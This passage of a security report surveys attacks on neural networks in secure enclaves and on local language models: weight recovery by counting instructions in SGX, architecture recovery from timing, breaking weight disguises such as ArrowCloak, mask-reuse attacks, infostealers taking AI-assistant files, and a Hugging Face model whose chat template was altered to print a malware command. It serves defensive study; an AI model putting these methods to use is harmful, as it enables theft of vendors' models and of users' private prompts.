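Spielman and colleagues found a way to recover weights without timing anything. Many activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, calculate an exponential (e raised to the power x). The usual code for this returns early if x is above 88.72, because the result is too large for the 32-bit format, or below about −103.97, because the result is too close to zero. In the mathematics library that Intel supplies for SGX, these early returns take 17 and 18 instructions, and ordinary values of x take many more.

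An administrator who counts instructions can therefore tell when a neuron's sum crosses one of these thresholds. Suppose a neuron has one input, a secret weight w of 0.15 and a secret bias b of 0.2. The attacker raises the input until the first shortcut appears, at 590.14, and lowers it until the second appears, at −694.48. This gives two equations:

590.14w + b = 88.72

−694.48w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1,284.62w = 192.69, so w is 0.15 and b is 0.2. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so the attacker needs 12 equations. The attacker gets them by holding ten inputs at small random values and searching over values of the remaining one, then repeating the search with other values for the ten.

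The main target was a network that predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. It had 100 neurons in its first layer, followed by layers of 10 and 1, and ran inside SGX on a version of TensorFlow made for microcontrollers. The first layer had 1,100 weights and 100 biases, and the attack recovered all of them. The number of times the attacker had to run the network was roughly

Q = P × N × S

where P is the number of unknowns per neuron, N the number of neurons and S the number of search steps. With 20 steps this is 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 runs, and with 55 steps it is 66,000. In a sample log, the first 1,439 runs took 953 seconds. At that rate, the shorter attack would take about four and a half hours and the longer one about twelve.

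| Search steps | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 786 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 55 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

The attack gains little after about 25 steps. Spielman and colleagues report a precision of more than five decimal places in their introduction, but three or more in their results. The difference probably comes from a few badly recovered values that raise the average error. In the one neuron they print in full, all 11 recovered weights are within 0.0000001 of the true values. They suspect that neurons with very small weights cause the large errors, and found that adding three equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28%.

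A second network, which multiplied two numbers, had layers of 4, 8 and 1 neurons and used sigmoid in the first two layers. The leak came from TensorFlow's own sigmoid code, which skips part of the calculation for inputs above 16.6 or below −9. The attack again recovered the first layer, but not the second. Sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker could no longer reach the thresholds by feeding large numbers into the next layer. For one second-layer neuron with five unknowns, the attacker found 35 usable points but couldn't determine the signs, so couldn't solve for the weights.

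The attacker needs administrator rights, the enclave's code, the network's architecture and control over the inputs. Unlike the subnormal attack, this one doesn't require seeing the network's outputs. An enclave that rescaled its inputs to a fixed range would block the fast search. The transcription application would probably have this protection by accident if it did all its sound processing inside the enclave.

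Whether a library leaks depends partly on incidental details of how it is built and run. Spielman and colleagues' survey found no input-dependent memory accesses in the four functions it checked in the full version of TensorFlow. PyTorch's sigmoid did leak, because it used the system's ordinary exponential function. Its softmax was safe only if the program used the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once without branching. A program inside SGX typically has to rely on outside software to find out which instructions the processor supports, so an administrator could falsify that information and make the program use the leaky version. In the microcontroller version of TensorFlow, whether ReLU leaked depended on the compiler's optimisation setting.

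### Reading the architecture from instruction times

The weight attacks above require a known architecture. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to recover the architecture of a model running inside SGX. They also interrupt the enclave after each instruction, but record how long each step took. A single timing reveals almost nothing, because most instructions take only a few cycles and the interruption adds noise, but a long series reveals more because each function runs its own sequence of instructions.

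The attack used a neural network trained to recognise which function was running at each point in the trace. A second statistical model then detected repeated blocks of instructions within a function, which reveal the sizes of layers. For example, one library adds a bias to each of a layer's outputs in a loop, so if the body of the loop appears 300 times, the layer has 300 outputs.

The researchers trained the system on 300 randomly generated image networks and tested it on 100 others for each of three libraries.

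| Library | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy for one network |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% |

Accuracy here means the share of a network's layer types and settings that the attack identified correctly, not the share of networks it identified without a mistake. The attack got the number of layers right in every test. It had the most trouble with the settings of max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each small area. It identified those settings correctly 71% of the time on Darknet and 58% on TensorFlow Lite.

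Park and colleagues tested the attack on a desktop with an Intel i7-10700. They reserved a core for the enclave, fixed the clock frequency and averaged 50 traces of each target. An administrator can reserve a core and fix the clock frequency, but a plug-in can't. The attacker also has to know which library and version the enclave contains and have a copy of the enclave's program to study. The random test networks followed the same 24 layer patterns as the training networks, so they were only a limited test of how well the attack works on other designs. However, the attack also identified every layer type in LeNet and VGG-7, two published networks that didn't fit these patterns, though it got a few of the layers' settings wrong.

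The attack recovers no weights, but it helped the researchers construct altered images that the target misclassified. LeNet misclassified 57.8% of the images built with the recovered architecture, compared with at most 34% of those built with other architectures.

### Why a large language model is a harder target

Unlike a chatbot, the networks in these experiments were tiny or moderately small, and their inputs could be adjusted in very small steps, which both weight attacks require. A language model accepts tokens, and each token selects a fixed row of numbers from the embedding table. The attacker can replace one word with another, but can't raise an input from 590.13 to 590.14. Most language models also rescale the numbers before each main calculation, which keeps them far from the thresholds at 88.72 and −103.97.

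The work required is also far more than these methods have been used for. At 20 runs per weight, a model with 4 billion weights would need 80 billion runs. If the processor performs eight multiplications per instruction, one token takes at least 500 million instructions. If each interruption takes 9,000 clock cycles, about the size of the readings in Park and colleagues' example traces, stepping through one token would take about 26 minutes on a 2.9 GHz processor. An administrator could save time by stepping through only selected functions, since page accesses show when these start.

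Some parts of a language model might still leak. Spielman and colleagues note that these models use several functions built on the exponential, but leave attacking them to future work. The architecture would be easier to recover than the weights, but it is often already published.

The user's text may be more exposed than the weights. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model described earlier, each row of the embedding table takes about 4 KB, roughly one memory page. If such a model ran on the main processor inside an enclave, an administrator watching page accesses could probably narrow each token to one or two candidates. This would matter on a company laptop or a rented server, where the administrator is not the person typing.

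*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, describes the leaks specific to language models in enclaves as an open problem that nobody has studied systematically. *SparSEEty*, published three months later, describes how to extract tokens from systems that speed up a language model by skipping parts of it.

Some server enclaves can already hold large language models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights running entirely inside enclaves on processors and graphics chips. Other enclaves are much smaller, such as the one on the test server in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), which had only 4 GB of SGX memory.

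### Code that takes the same path for every input

A developer can prevent Spielman and colleagues' attack by writing activation functions that always run the same instructions. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential with a ratio of two short polynomials, which needs the same arithmetic for every input. For very large or small inputs, where the function levels off, the code calculates both results and selects one with bitwise operations instead of a branch.

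On an Arm microcontroller, this made sigmoid and tanh faster and ReLU slower.

| Function | Ordinary version | Constant-time version |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12 cycles | 88 cycles |
| Sigmoid | About 221 cycles | 88 cycles |
| Tanh | About 403 cycles | 88 cycles |

The ordinary ReLU already took the same time for every input on this chip. Tyvodar and colleagues added unnecessary arithmetic to it so that an observer couldn't tell which of the three functions a network was using. The extra 76 cycles add little to the running time of a neuron with hundreds of inputs, because it calculates ReLU only once, after hundreds of multiplications. The approximation also loses little accuracy: its largest error for tanh is 0.0001.

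The researchers also tested a defence with lower overhead, adding a random delay to each function. After about 2,000 measurements, an attacker could still tell the functions apart by their average times.

These results come from tests of single functions on a microcontroller, not of a whole network or an enclave. Compilers can also reintroduce branches, so a developer has to check the compiled program. Constant-time activation functions would not stop the subnormal attack, because that leak comes from the multiplications before them.

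Data-oblivious code applies the same idea to the whole calculation. In *TENNOR*, Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) call a computation oblivious if any two inputs of the same length produce memory access patterns that an observer can't distinguish. A general technique called oblivious RAM achieves this by adding unnecessary reads and writes and regularly moving the data around, but it is very slow.

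Most neural networks don't need anything so elaborate. Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) observed in *PRIVADO* that nearly all of a network's memory accesses are the same for every input. The exceptions mostly come from branches that either change a value or leave it alone, as in ReLU. Their tool automatically replaces these branches with an instruction that performs either action without revealing which. Across 11 image networks in SGX, this increased the running time by 17.18% on average.

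Grover and colleagues wanted to protect the user's input as well as the weights. They had shown that the pattern of ReLU branches reveals which neurons are active, which was enough to identify a handwritten digit 97% of the time and the subject of a small colour photograph 71% of the time. Their tool removes these patterns but doesn't address timing. It would stop the exponential attack only if the developer also applied it to the underlying mathematics library.

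Some networks save work by calculating only the neurons that matter for a particular input, and these are much harder to make oblivious. Qu and colleagues designed a method for training such networks that was 13 to 470 times faster than one based on oblivious RAM, in one case cutting training time from 208 hours to 26 minutes. The method protects training but not everyday use, and it also doesn't address timing attacks.

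None of these methods hides the architecture. Constant-time code runs the same steps for every input, but a layer with 300 outputs still takes more steps than one with 200. Park and colleagues therefore expect such code to have limited effect on their attack. A developer could pad every layer to a standard size, but this would add many unnecessary calculations.

### Making single steps and energy readings less useful

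Intel's AEX-Notify counters single-stepping by letting an enclave respond to interrupts. Before the enclave resumes, a short routine loads the pages the enclave is about to use, so its next instructions run too quickly for the attacker's timer to reliably interrupt them one at a time. Park and colleagues recommend AEX-Notify as a defense against their attack.

AEX-Notify only works if the processor supports it and the developer switches it on. Some older processors don't support it, according to *Obelix*. Intel's SGX development kit has included the necessary routine since version 2.22, but Park and colleagues found that most other popular kits did not yet support AEX-Notify. The defense also leaves page faults visible, so Spielman and colleagues conclude that it can't fully stop their attack. *AEX-NStep* (2025) has since presented attacks on SGX that count interrupts probabilistically, which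 suggests that an attacker may not need perfectly regular steps.

Researchers have also single-stepped Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which protect whole virtual machines, and Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones. TDX lets a random number of instructions run after an interrupt to make this harder. *Obelix* reported no known proposals for a countermeasure for SEV or Arm's newer design, CCA, as of September 2025. SEV also encrypts data predictably, and an attack called HyperTheft used the resulting repetitions in the encrypted data to train a network that behaved like the protected one.

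Administrators can still read the processor's energy counters. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that used these counters to recover weights from networks in SGX, although it worked only for networks with ReLU layers. The noise that Intel adds to the readings, described earlier, hinders such attacks when SGX is on, but it also makes measurements less exact for legitimate users.

### Which laptops have SGX?

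SGX has disappeared from new consumer processors. It arrived in 2015 with the sixth generation of Intel's Core chips, according to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*. Intel's data sheet for the twelfth generation lists it as deprecated, while ASUS's *Which Intel Platforms Can Be Used to Play Ultra HD Blu-Ray Discs?* dates its removal to the eleventh. Intel's support staff confirmed the eleventh-generation date for desktop chips in reply to forum user X99, who knew of only two or three desktop applications that used SGX. Intel still offers it in Xeon processors, which mostly go into servers and workstations.

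The i7-10700 that Park and colleagues attacked is therefore from the last desktop generation with SGX. Their results apply to older computers with similar processors and, if the method also works on them, to servers.

Playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a computer required SGX, which kept the film's copy protection out of the owner's reach. Newer Core processors lack SGX, so computers that use them can't play the discs. A vendor who tied the transcription application to SGX would likewise exclude most customers with recent laptops. Older consumer chips also use EPID for remote attestation, which Intel has dropped from its newer Xeon Scalable processors, so a vendor supporting both would need two attestation systems.

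The maker could instead run the transcription network in an enclave on a server. The laptop's owner would never receive the model file, but their recordings would have to leave the laptop, and the server's administrator, rather than the owner, could count instructions.

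## What leaks when only part of the model is protected?

The enclaves on users' machines are usually too small and too slow to run a whole network. The phone development board used in *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left applications 14 MB of protected memory, while one of the test networks took up 242 MB. An enclave on the main processor also normally can't use the graphics chip safely. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an increase in running time of up to 50 times for a fully enclosed network, and *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports 112 times for language models.

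Designers therefore split the work so that the graphics chip multiplies inputs by weights and the enclave does the rest. These multiplications take up about 99% of the running time of the small MobileNet network, according to *ShadowNet*. But the machine's owner can read the graphics chip's memory, so designers have to make sure that the weights there are of little use to the owner.

### What the designers promise

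Li and colleagues define the goal as black-box, label-only protection. The computer's owner, who sees everything outside the enclave, should be no better off than someone who can only submit inputs and see the final labels, such as "cat" or "dog". The designs don't try to stop that person from training an imitation on the labels, which typically takes tens of thousands of queries and gives a worse copy.

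Researchers test a design by simulating a theft. They take a public network, insert whatever weights the design exposes, and train the result on a small number of the protected network's answers. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a protected network that is right 90% of the time. The design has failed if the exposed weights let a thief make a copy that is right 85% of the time, when a thief with only the answers could reach 60%.

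These tests assume that the enclave itself leaks nothing. An owner who can single-step the enclave may learn more than they show.

### Hiding some of the layers

The simplest design keeps a few layers in the enclave and runs the rest on the graphics chip. Researchers have chosen different parts to hide, including the first layers, the last layers, some middle layers, the largest weights, and the steps between the multiplications.

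These designs work poorly if the vendor started from a public network. Vendors often fine-tune such a network, meaning they train it further on their own data, which usually changes the weights only slightly. The laptop's owner can download the same public network and use its layers in place of the hidden ones. The result is close to the vendor's network, and a little training on outputs from the vendor's network improves it.

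Li and colleagues tested one design of each of the five kinds in this way, extending experiments from *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). The thefts were 3.85 to 4.56 times as successful as those using only labels, compared with 4.57 times when the whole network was exposed. The weakest designs therefore protected almost nothing. Hiding more layers helps, but the right number differs between networks and datasets, and a vendor would have to simulate many thefts to find it.

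*TensorShield* uses the public network to decide what to hide. It gives each tensor (here, a block of weights within a layer) a score:

score = importance × (1 − similarity)

Importance is how much changes to the tensor improved the network during training. Similarity is how closely the private network's attention to different parts of an image matches the public network's at that tensor. If they match perfectly, the score is zero, because the owner could get much the same thing from the public network. The designer protects tensors in order, starting with the highest score, until a simulated thief does at most about one percentage point better than a thief who has only labels.

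*TensorShield* ran 5.85 times faster on average than designs that protect every layer. But this way of choosing tensors only guarantees protection against the simulated thief, and a better attack might use tensors that received a low score.

### Adding private slices to a public network

Li and colleagues attribute the leak to vendors training the whole network before splitting it, which lets the private data influence weights throughout the network. TEESlice splits the network before training on the private data. The graphics chip runs an unchanged public network, and the vendor trains additional parts, called slices, that run in the enclave. The slices start out large, and the system then removes as many as it can without losing too much accuracy.

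The owner can read the public network on the graphics chip but could have downloaded it anyway. In the team's tests, a network protected this way was as hard to copy as a fully enclosed one, with no detectable loss of accuracy and about a tenth of the computation. This design would suit the transcription vendor if its network started from a public speech model. A vendor that trained its network from scratch has no public part to put on the graphics chip.

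For language models, the private part can be a set of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping all the adapters in the enclave causes a lot of slow traffic between the enclave and the rest of the machine. It keeps only the most sensitive adapters in the enclave and moves the rest to the graphics chip. This makes the model faster, but the vendor again has to judge which private weights are harmless to reveal.

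### Disguising the weights

A vendor can also leave its network unchanged and disguise the weights before sending them to the graphics chip. The basic method is to multiply each column of a weight matrix by a secret number and shuffle the columns. ShadowNet also adds random masks to the columns.

Suppose a layer's secret weights form a two-by-two matrix with columns (1, 3) and (2, 1), and the input is (1, 2). The correct output is

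(1 × 1 + 2 × 3, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1) = (7, 4)

The enclave multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, then swaps them. The graphics chip receives the columns (6, 3) and (2, 6), and calculates (12, 14). The enclave swaps these back to (14, 12) and divides them by 2 and 3 to get (7, 4). This saves no work for such a small matrix, but with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the graphics chip would do a million multiplications and the enclave only a thousand divisions.

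The enclave must also hide the numbers that pass between layers. An owner who saw enough of a layer's inputs and correct outputs could calculate the weights by solving equations. ShadowNet therefore adds random numbers to each hidden layer's input and later subtracts their effect.

ShadowNet made the four test networks 61% to 221% slower on the development board's main processor. Using the graphics chip reduced the running time by only 9% to 13% for three of them and increased it for the fourth, because the work kept switching between the two processors.

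Scaling and shuffling don't change a column's direction, which is the ratio between its entries. In the example, the second entry is three times the first in both (1, 3) and (2, 6). Suppose the public network's columns are (1.1, 2.9) and (2, 1.1), with ratios of about 2.6 and 0.55. The owner sees ratios of 0.5 and 3 on the graphics chip and can easily match each column to its public counterpart.

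In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this to attack five disguises, including ShadowNet's. They measured the difference in direction between columns on a scale where 0 means identical and about 1 means unrelated. On average, a fine-tuned column differed from its public original by 0.0006 and from the next closest column by 0.80. After matching the columns, they estimated the scaling and trained the copy on a few of the protected network's answers. The thefts were 1.67 times as successful as those using only labels, while thefts with no protection in place were 1.70 times as successful.

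ShadowNet came with a mathematical proof that an observer can't tell which of many possible sets of weights is the real one. The proof assumes that these sets are equally likely, but an observer with the public network knows that some are much more likely than others.

### How ArrowCloak hides directions

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a new disguise, ArrowCloak. It scales and shuffles the columns and also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each. In the example, the secret vector could be (3, 4), the sum of the two original columns. The enclave would add it once to the first column and twice to the second.

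| Step | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| After scaling by 2 and 3 | (2, 6) | (6, 3) |
| After adding the secret vector | (5, 10) | (12, 11) |
| After swapping | (12, 11) | (5, 10) |

The graphics chip now calculates (34, 25). The enclave swaps the two numbers to get (25, 34) and multiplies the input by the secret vector, which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. It subtracts 11 from the first number and 22 from the second to get (14, 12), then divides by 2 and 3 to get (7, 4) again.

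The ratios on the graphics chip are now about 0.92 and 2, so they no longer match the public network's. In tests, the earlier attack did only about 10% better than a theft using labels alone. ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than a network kept entirely in SGX, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the 50- and 112-fold slowdowns cited for full enclosure. These figures come from different hardware and models, so a vendor would have to measure the benefit for its own product.

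### How researchers broke ArrowCloak

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (August 2026) broke ArrowCloak by using the fact that it adds multiples of the same vector to every column.

In the example, multiplying a column's first entry by 4 and its second by −3, then adding the results, removes the secret vector, because any multiple of (3, 4) gives zero. The disguised column (5, 10) gives −10, the same as (2, 6) before the vector was added. Likewise, (12, 11) and (6, 3) both give 15.

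The attacker doesn't know the secret vector, but it strongly affects all the columns of a large matrix. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which the columns vary most, which was within 0.032 degrees of the secret vector's direction in the layers tested. The attacker removes this direction from both the disguised and public columns, then matches them by comparing the directions of what is left. Removing one direction leaves enough to compare because the columns in BERT, an older language model from Google, have at least 768 entries. The attacker then estimates how the enclave scaled each column and how much of the secret vector it added, and reverses both steps.

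The attack put 99.92% to 100% of the columns back in their original positions across six combinations of network and task. For the three classification networks, the copies were about as accurate as the originals.

| Network and task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy gives the original's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, photographs | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, positive or negative reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
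| GPT-2, positive or negative reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds on a workstation, without querying the protected network. *Game of Arrows* suggests changing the secret numbers regularly, but this wouldn't help, because the attack needs only one copy of the disguised weights.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers have used to build encryption systems. To show this, they needed to prove that anyone who could undo the disguise could also solve learning with errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the designers only rewrote the disguise in a form that resembles that problem.

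The attack requires the exact public network the vendor started from. With a separately trained version of GPT-2, it placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. But the owner can try several public networks, because the right one matches far better than the others. The networks used in the tests were small and old by current standards. According to the team's analysis, a larger matrix should make the secret vector easier to find, but the calculation takes longer. The time grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's width, so a matrix 4,096 columns wide would take about 150 times as long as one 768 columns wide, which is still feasible for a determined owner.

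Liu and colleagues used BERT on the review task to test whether adding more secret vectors would fix the disguise. The last column of the table compares the enclave's extra arithmetic with the arithmetic it would save by using the graphics chip.

| Secret vectors | Copy gives the original's answer | Enclave's extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
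| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the copy is no more accurate than random guessing between two answers. But the enclave then does as much arithmetic as it would if it did the multiplications itself.

*LoRO* also uses masks with a simple shared structure, and reports running times only 1.49 times those of an unprotected model. Liu and colleagues didn't test it, so it is unknown whether a similar attack would work. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, concludes that existing fast disguises are insecure and secure ones are slow, and proposes another design. Some disguises may have remained unbroken because few people have tried to break them. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the defence papers concern theft of intellectual property such as models, but only about a quarter of the attack papers do.

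### Reusing random masks

A vendor that trained its network from scratch would be safe from attacks that compare the weights with a public network. But it could still be vulnerable to the attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, which doesn't need a public network.

The attack targets designs like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and adds random masks to some of the numbers it sends to the graphics chip. To remove a mask's effect, the enclave needs the result of putting that mask through the same multiplication. Calculating this for a new mask takes as much work as the multiplication sent to the graphics chip. With new masks every time, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 took 187 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 3.61 seconds when the enclave mixed each mask from a small fixed set prepared at startup.

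This design is weak because the enclave mixes its masks from a fixed set of vectors. It uses them to mask numbers that come from the graphics chip, which the owner controls. If the owner sends only zeros, the enclave returns the mask alone. If the set has ten vectors, the owner needs only 11 or 12 such replies to work out every mask the enclave can produce, and can then filter the masks out of later replies. Next, the owner sends a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and sees where the 1 ends up. Repeating this for every position reveals how the enclave shuffled the numbers, which lets the owner put the weights back in order.

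The researchers attacked a simulation of the design and recovered one layer's secrets in about six minutes. Like ArrowCloak, the design was vulnerable because the enclave reused a small number of secrets to save work.

### Running a whole language model in TrustZone

TZ-LLM (Wang et al., 2025) leaves no readable weights outside the protected part of the device. It uses Arm TrustZone, which divides a device's processor and memory into a normal part and a protected part with its own small operating system.

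A phone usually sets aside its protected memory when it starts, and permanently reserving 8 GB for a language model would leave too little for other applications. TZ-LLM instead borrows the memory when someone uses the model. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so TZ-LLM can load and decrypt later layers while it computes the earlier ones.

The model also needs the neural chip, a shared processor that runs neural networks for phone applications. Without it, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the test board. TZ-LLM lets the normal operating system schedule the chip, but a small driver in the protected part starts the model's jobs. During these jobs, the normal operating system can't control the chip or read the memory it uses.

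In benchmarks, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than with an unprotected model that also had to load from storage, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the first token took 8.1% to 21.2% longer in two of the three benchmarks. In the third, it took at least 2.5 times as long, because the shorter prompts left less computation to overlap with loading. The prototype ran on a single-board computer with a Rockchip processor, not on a phone. A seller of a single application probably couldn't install such a system, because it requires changes to the device's operating systems.

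The normal operating system can still see how much memory each block of weights needs and how long the neural chip's jobs take. Wang and colleagues say this might reveal the model's architecture but not its weights, and they suggest hiding it with dummy loads and calculations. As of November 2025, they knew of "no public reports of side-channel attacks successfully stealing on-device LLM parameters".

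The later attacks described so far don't clearly contradict this. *Kraken* targets only the weights added to a known public model, and it measures a graphics chip rather than a phone's protected mode. The attack on reused masks can recover a language model's weights, but it exploits the design's mathematics rather than a side channel. The statement seems to hold for complete language models. But this is only weak evidence that their weights are safe, because few devices run language models in a protected mode and researchers have had little reason to attack them.

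### Graphics chips with a protected mode

A graphics chip with its own protected mode can run the network without revealing the weights to the owner, so the vendor doesn't need to disguise them. NVIDIA introduced such a mode with its Hopper server chips, but Li and colleagues note that the GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer card, lacks it. In June 2024 that card cost less than $2,000, while an H100, a Hopper chip, cost about $30,000. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues still described mature support for such modes as largely limited to recent NVIDIA server chips.

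On phones, TZ-LLM and the earlier research system StrongBox show that TrustZone can protect work on a neural or graphics chip. Both require changes to the device's system software.

The example laptop's graphics chip probably has no protected mode. If the laptop also has a recent Intel Core processor, it lacks SGX, so the transcription vendor couldn't use SGX for a split design either. The vendor would have nowhere to keep TEESlice's private slices or ArrowCloak's secret vector.

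## Which route would a real attacker take?

Most of the attacks described so far work under the conditions stated in their papers. But a thief may have little reason to use a published side-channel attack if the rights it assumes also allow an easier way to get the same secret.

### The cheaper-route test

Applying the test means listing everything the attacker needs, including rights that the researchers mention only in passing, and then finding the most direct thing those rights permit. EZClone fails the test on an ordinary laptop, because the administrator rights it normally needs would also let the attacker copy the network. The instruction-counting attacks on SGX also need administrator rights, but they pass because an administrator can't read the enclave's memory.

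A plug-in's author usually has no need to attack a commercial product on someone else's computer. Every copy of the transcription application contains the same network, so they can buy a licence, install the application on their own computer and attack it as the computer's owner. The exception is a network that isn't on sale, such as one that a company has trained for its own staff.

Copying chat histories is faster and more reliable than the detokenization attack, as well as cheaper. Weiss and colleagues report training times for the attack that would cost up to $18 for the openings of answers or up to $306 for whole answers, at the $3 an hour that Yan and colleagues assumed for a graphics chip. The attacker pays this for each victim, and again whenever the server restarts. A program that copies chat histories needs only the file's location, which is usually the same on every machine with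 that application.

The test can mislead if the attacker cares about staying hidden. Security software may flag a program that opens another application's files or records the screen, but is less likely to flag one that times its own memory reads. A spy watching one lawyer might accept the extra effort and errors that come with timing, while a criminal collecting data from thousands of machines has little reason to.

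### Can the plug-in simply read the letters?

The main objection to the attacks on prompts and pictures is that the plug-in runs under the owner's account, so it may be able to open saved chats, read the chatbot's memory or record the screen. If any of these works, spying through the cache takes more effort and yields a worse copy of the same text. The plug-in can also query the local server, but that normally reveals which model the owner runs, not what the owner wrote.

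Hadad and Guri raise this objection. They reply that modern systems stop a malicious program from reading another program's data by isolating each program's memory and randomising its layout. Their threat model also rules out reading the victim's pictures and capturing the screen. They test none of these assumptions, and memory isolation doesn't protect picture files on disk or the contents of the screen. Randomisation makes data harder to find but doesn't restrict which programs can read it.

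With default settings, the reply largely holds for an Android application and for a program under another account. It fails completely for an ordinary program under the owner's account on Windows. On Ubuntu, which Hadad and Guri used, such a program normally can't read the chatbot's memory, or the screen under Wayland, but it can open the owner's picture files. On Fedora, it can also read the chatbot's memory. Among desktop systems, macOS comes closest to meeting the assumption, provided the owner hasn't already given the editor permission to record the screen or open protected folders.

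One half of their attack times how long the processor stays busy. A program under another account can do this, so it can learn a picture's shape when it has no easy way to see the picture. The other half counts the chatbot's cache misses, which normally requires the same account, and there the plug-in can usually open the picture itself. Counting helps only if the picture never reaches a readable file, for instance because the chat application took it straight from a camera, and the plug-in can't read the memory or the screen either.

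A sandboxed program under the owner's account fits the reply better, since it may have no access to the owner's documents. But the sandbox may also hide the chatbot's model file and its copy of the shared library, and the main attacks on text need one or the other. Without them, the program could still compete with the chatbot for the cache or the graphics chip, but it would learn much less detail.

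### What malware takes from AI assistants

Reports from 2026 show criminals taking the direct route of stealing files. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, keys and files and sends them to its operator. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Hudson Rock had found a case in which an infostealer took a victim's files for OpenClaw, the agent program that Weiss and colleagues attacked through the cache. The thief got a token for connecting to the agent, the private key that identifies the device, and the files in which the agent keeps notes about its user. Hudson Rock thinks these notes probably contained private messages and calendar entries. The malware copied the OpenClaw folder as part of a general search for certain file extensions and folder names, and had no feature specific to OpenClaw.

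Hudson Rock expected criminals to write dedicated tools, and some infostealers now look for AI assistants by name. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* lists several. Amatera collects data from the coding assistants Cline and Continue, Remus collects it from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode, and Djinn Stealer targets a similar set of assistants on macOS. The files can include prompt histories and whole conversation databases, depending on the assistant. Many operators can target another assistant by sending a new list of folders to machines they have already infected.

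Over three months, the security company Gen detected Amatera and Remus among tens of thousands of its Windows users. Rubín warns that the two counts may overlap and that a detection does not mean a successful infection. In October, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported Symantec's finding that another infostealer, Aoki, had also expanded its targets. Earlier versions concentrated on browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, while newer ones also take keys and session files for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. ITPro's *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* describes Windows malware that takes screenshots along with passwords and payment cards, which is the kind of access that Hadad and Guri rule out.

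Most of these assistants send prompts to a company's servers, and the criminals mainly seem to want keys they can sell or use. The reports therefore don't measure how often anyone steals conversations with a local model. But a local chatbot's history is often an ordinary file in the owner's account, and running the model locally doesn't protect it. Encrypting the file may not help either, because, as Rubín points out, malware can still get the data if the encryption key is stored next to it or if the application unlocks it for any program running as the user.

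Malicious code often gets onto a machine because the owner unwittingly runs it, for example by installing cracked software or following a fake CAPTCHA's instructions to run a command. A model file can also carry malicious code. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of the model file. The attacker later altered the chat template, which the software running the model applies to every prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. Someone, or an agent acting for them, presumably still has to run that command, so there were probably fewer infections than downloads. Code that arrives this way typically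 runs under the owner's account, where the direct routes are easiest.

No public report appears to document a side-channel attack on a neural network outside research, whether to steal a model or to read someone's prompts. Wang and colleagues' November 2025 statement covered only the theft of language-model weights on users' devices. The absence of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a program that times its own memory reads might pass as harmless. Antivirus companies collect thousands of infostealers, by contrast, and can read which files they look for. Those infostealers show that criminals can get much of what they want from files.

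### Local servers that strangers can reach

Some attackers don't need a program on the victim's machine, because a single setting opens Ollama to the network. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet over 293 days. Ibrahim and colleagues counted far fewer in one day, but the two counts are compatible because SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers only once, and about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the sightings.

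Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that could expose other people's conversations, which access to a server doesn't normally reveal. An attacker could upload a model file that declared more data than it contained. When Ollama converted the file, it read past the end and copied whatever came next in its memory, which could include other users' prompts, into a new model. The attacker could then have Ollama send that model to their own server. None of these steps required a password. Ollama has since released a fix.

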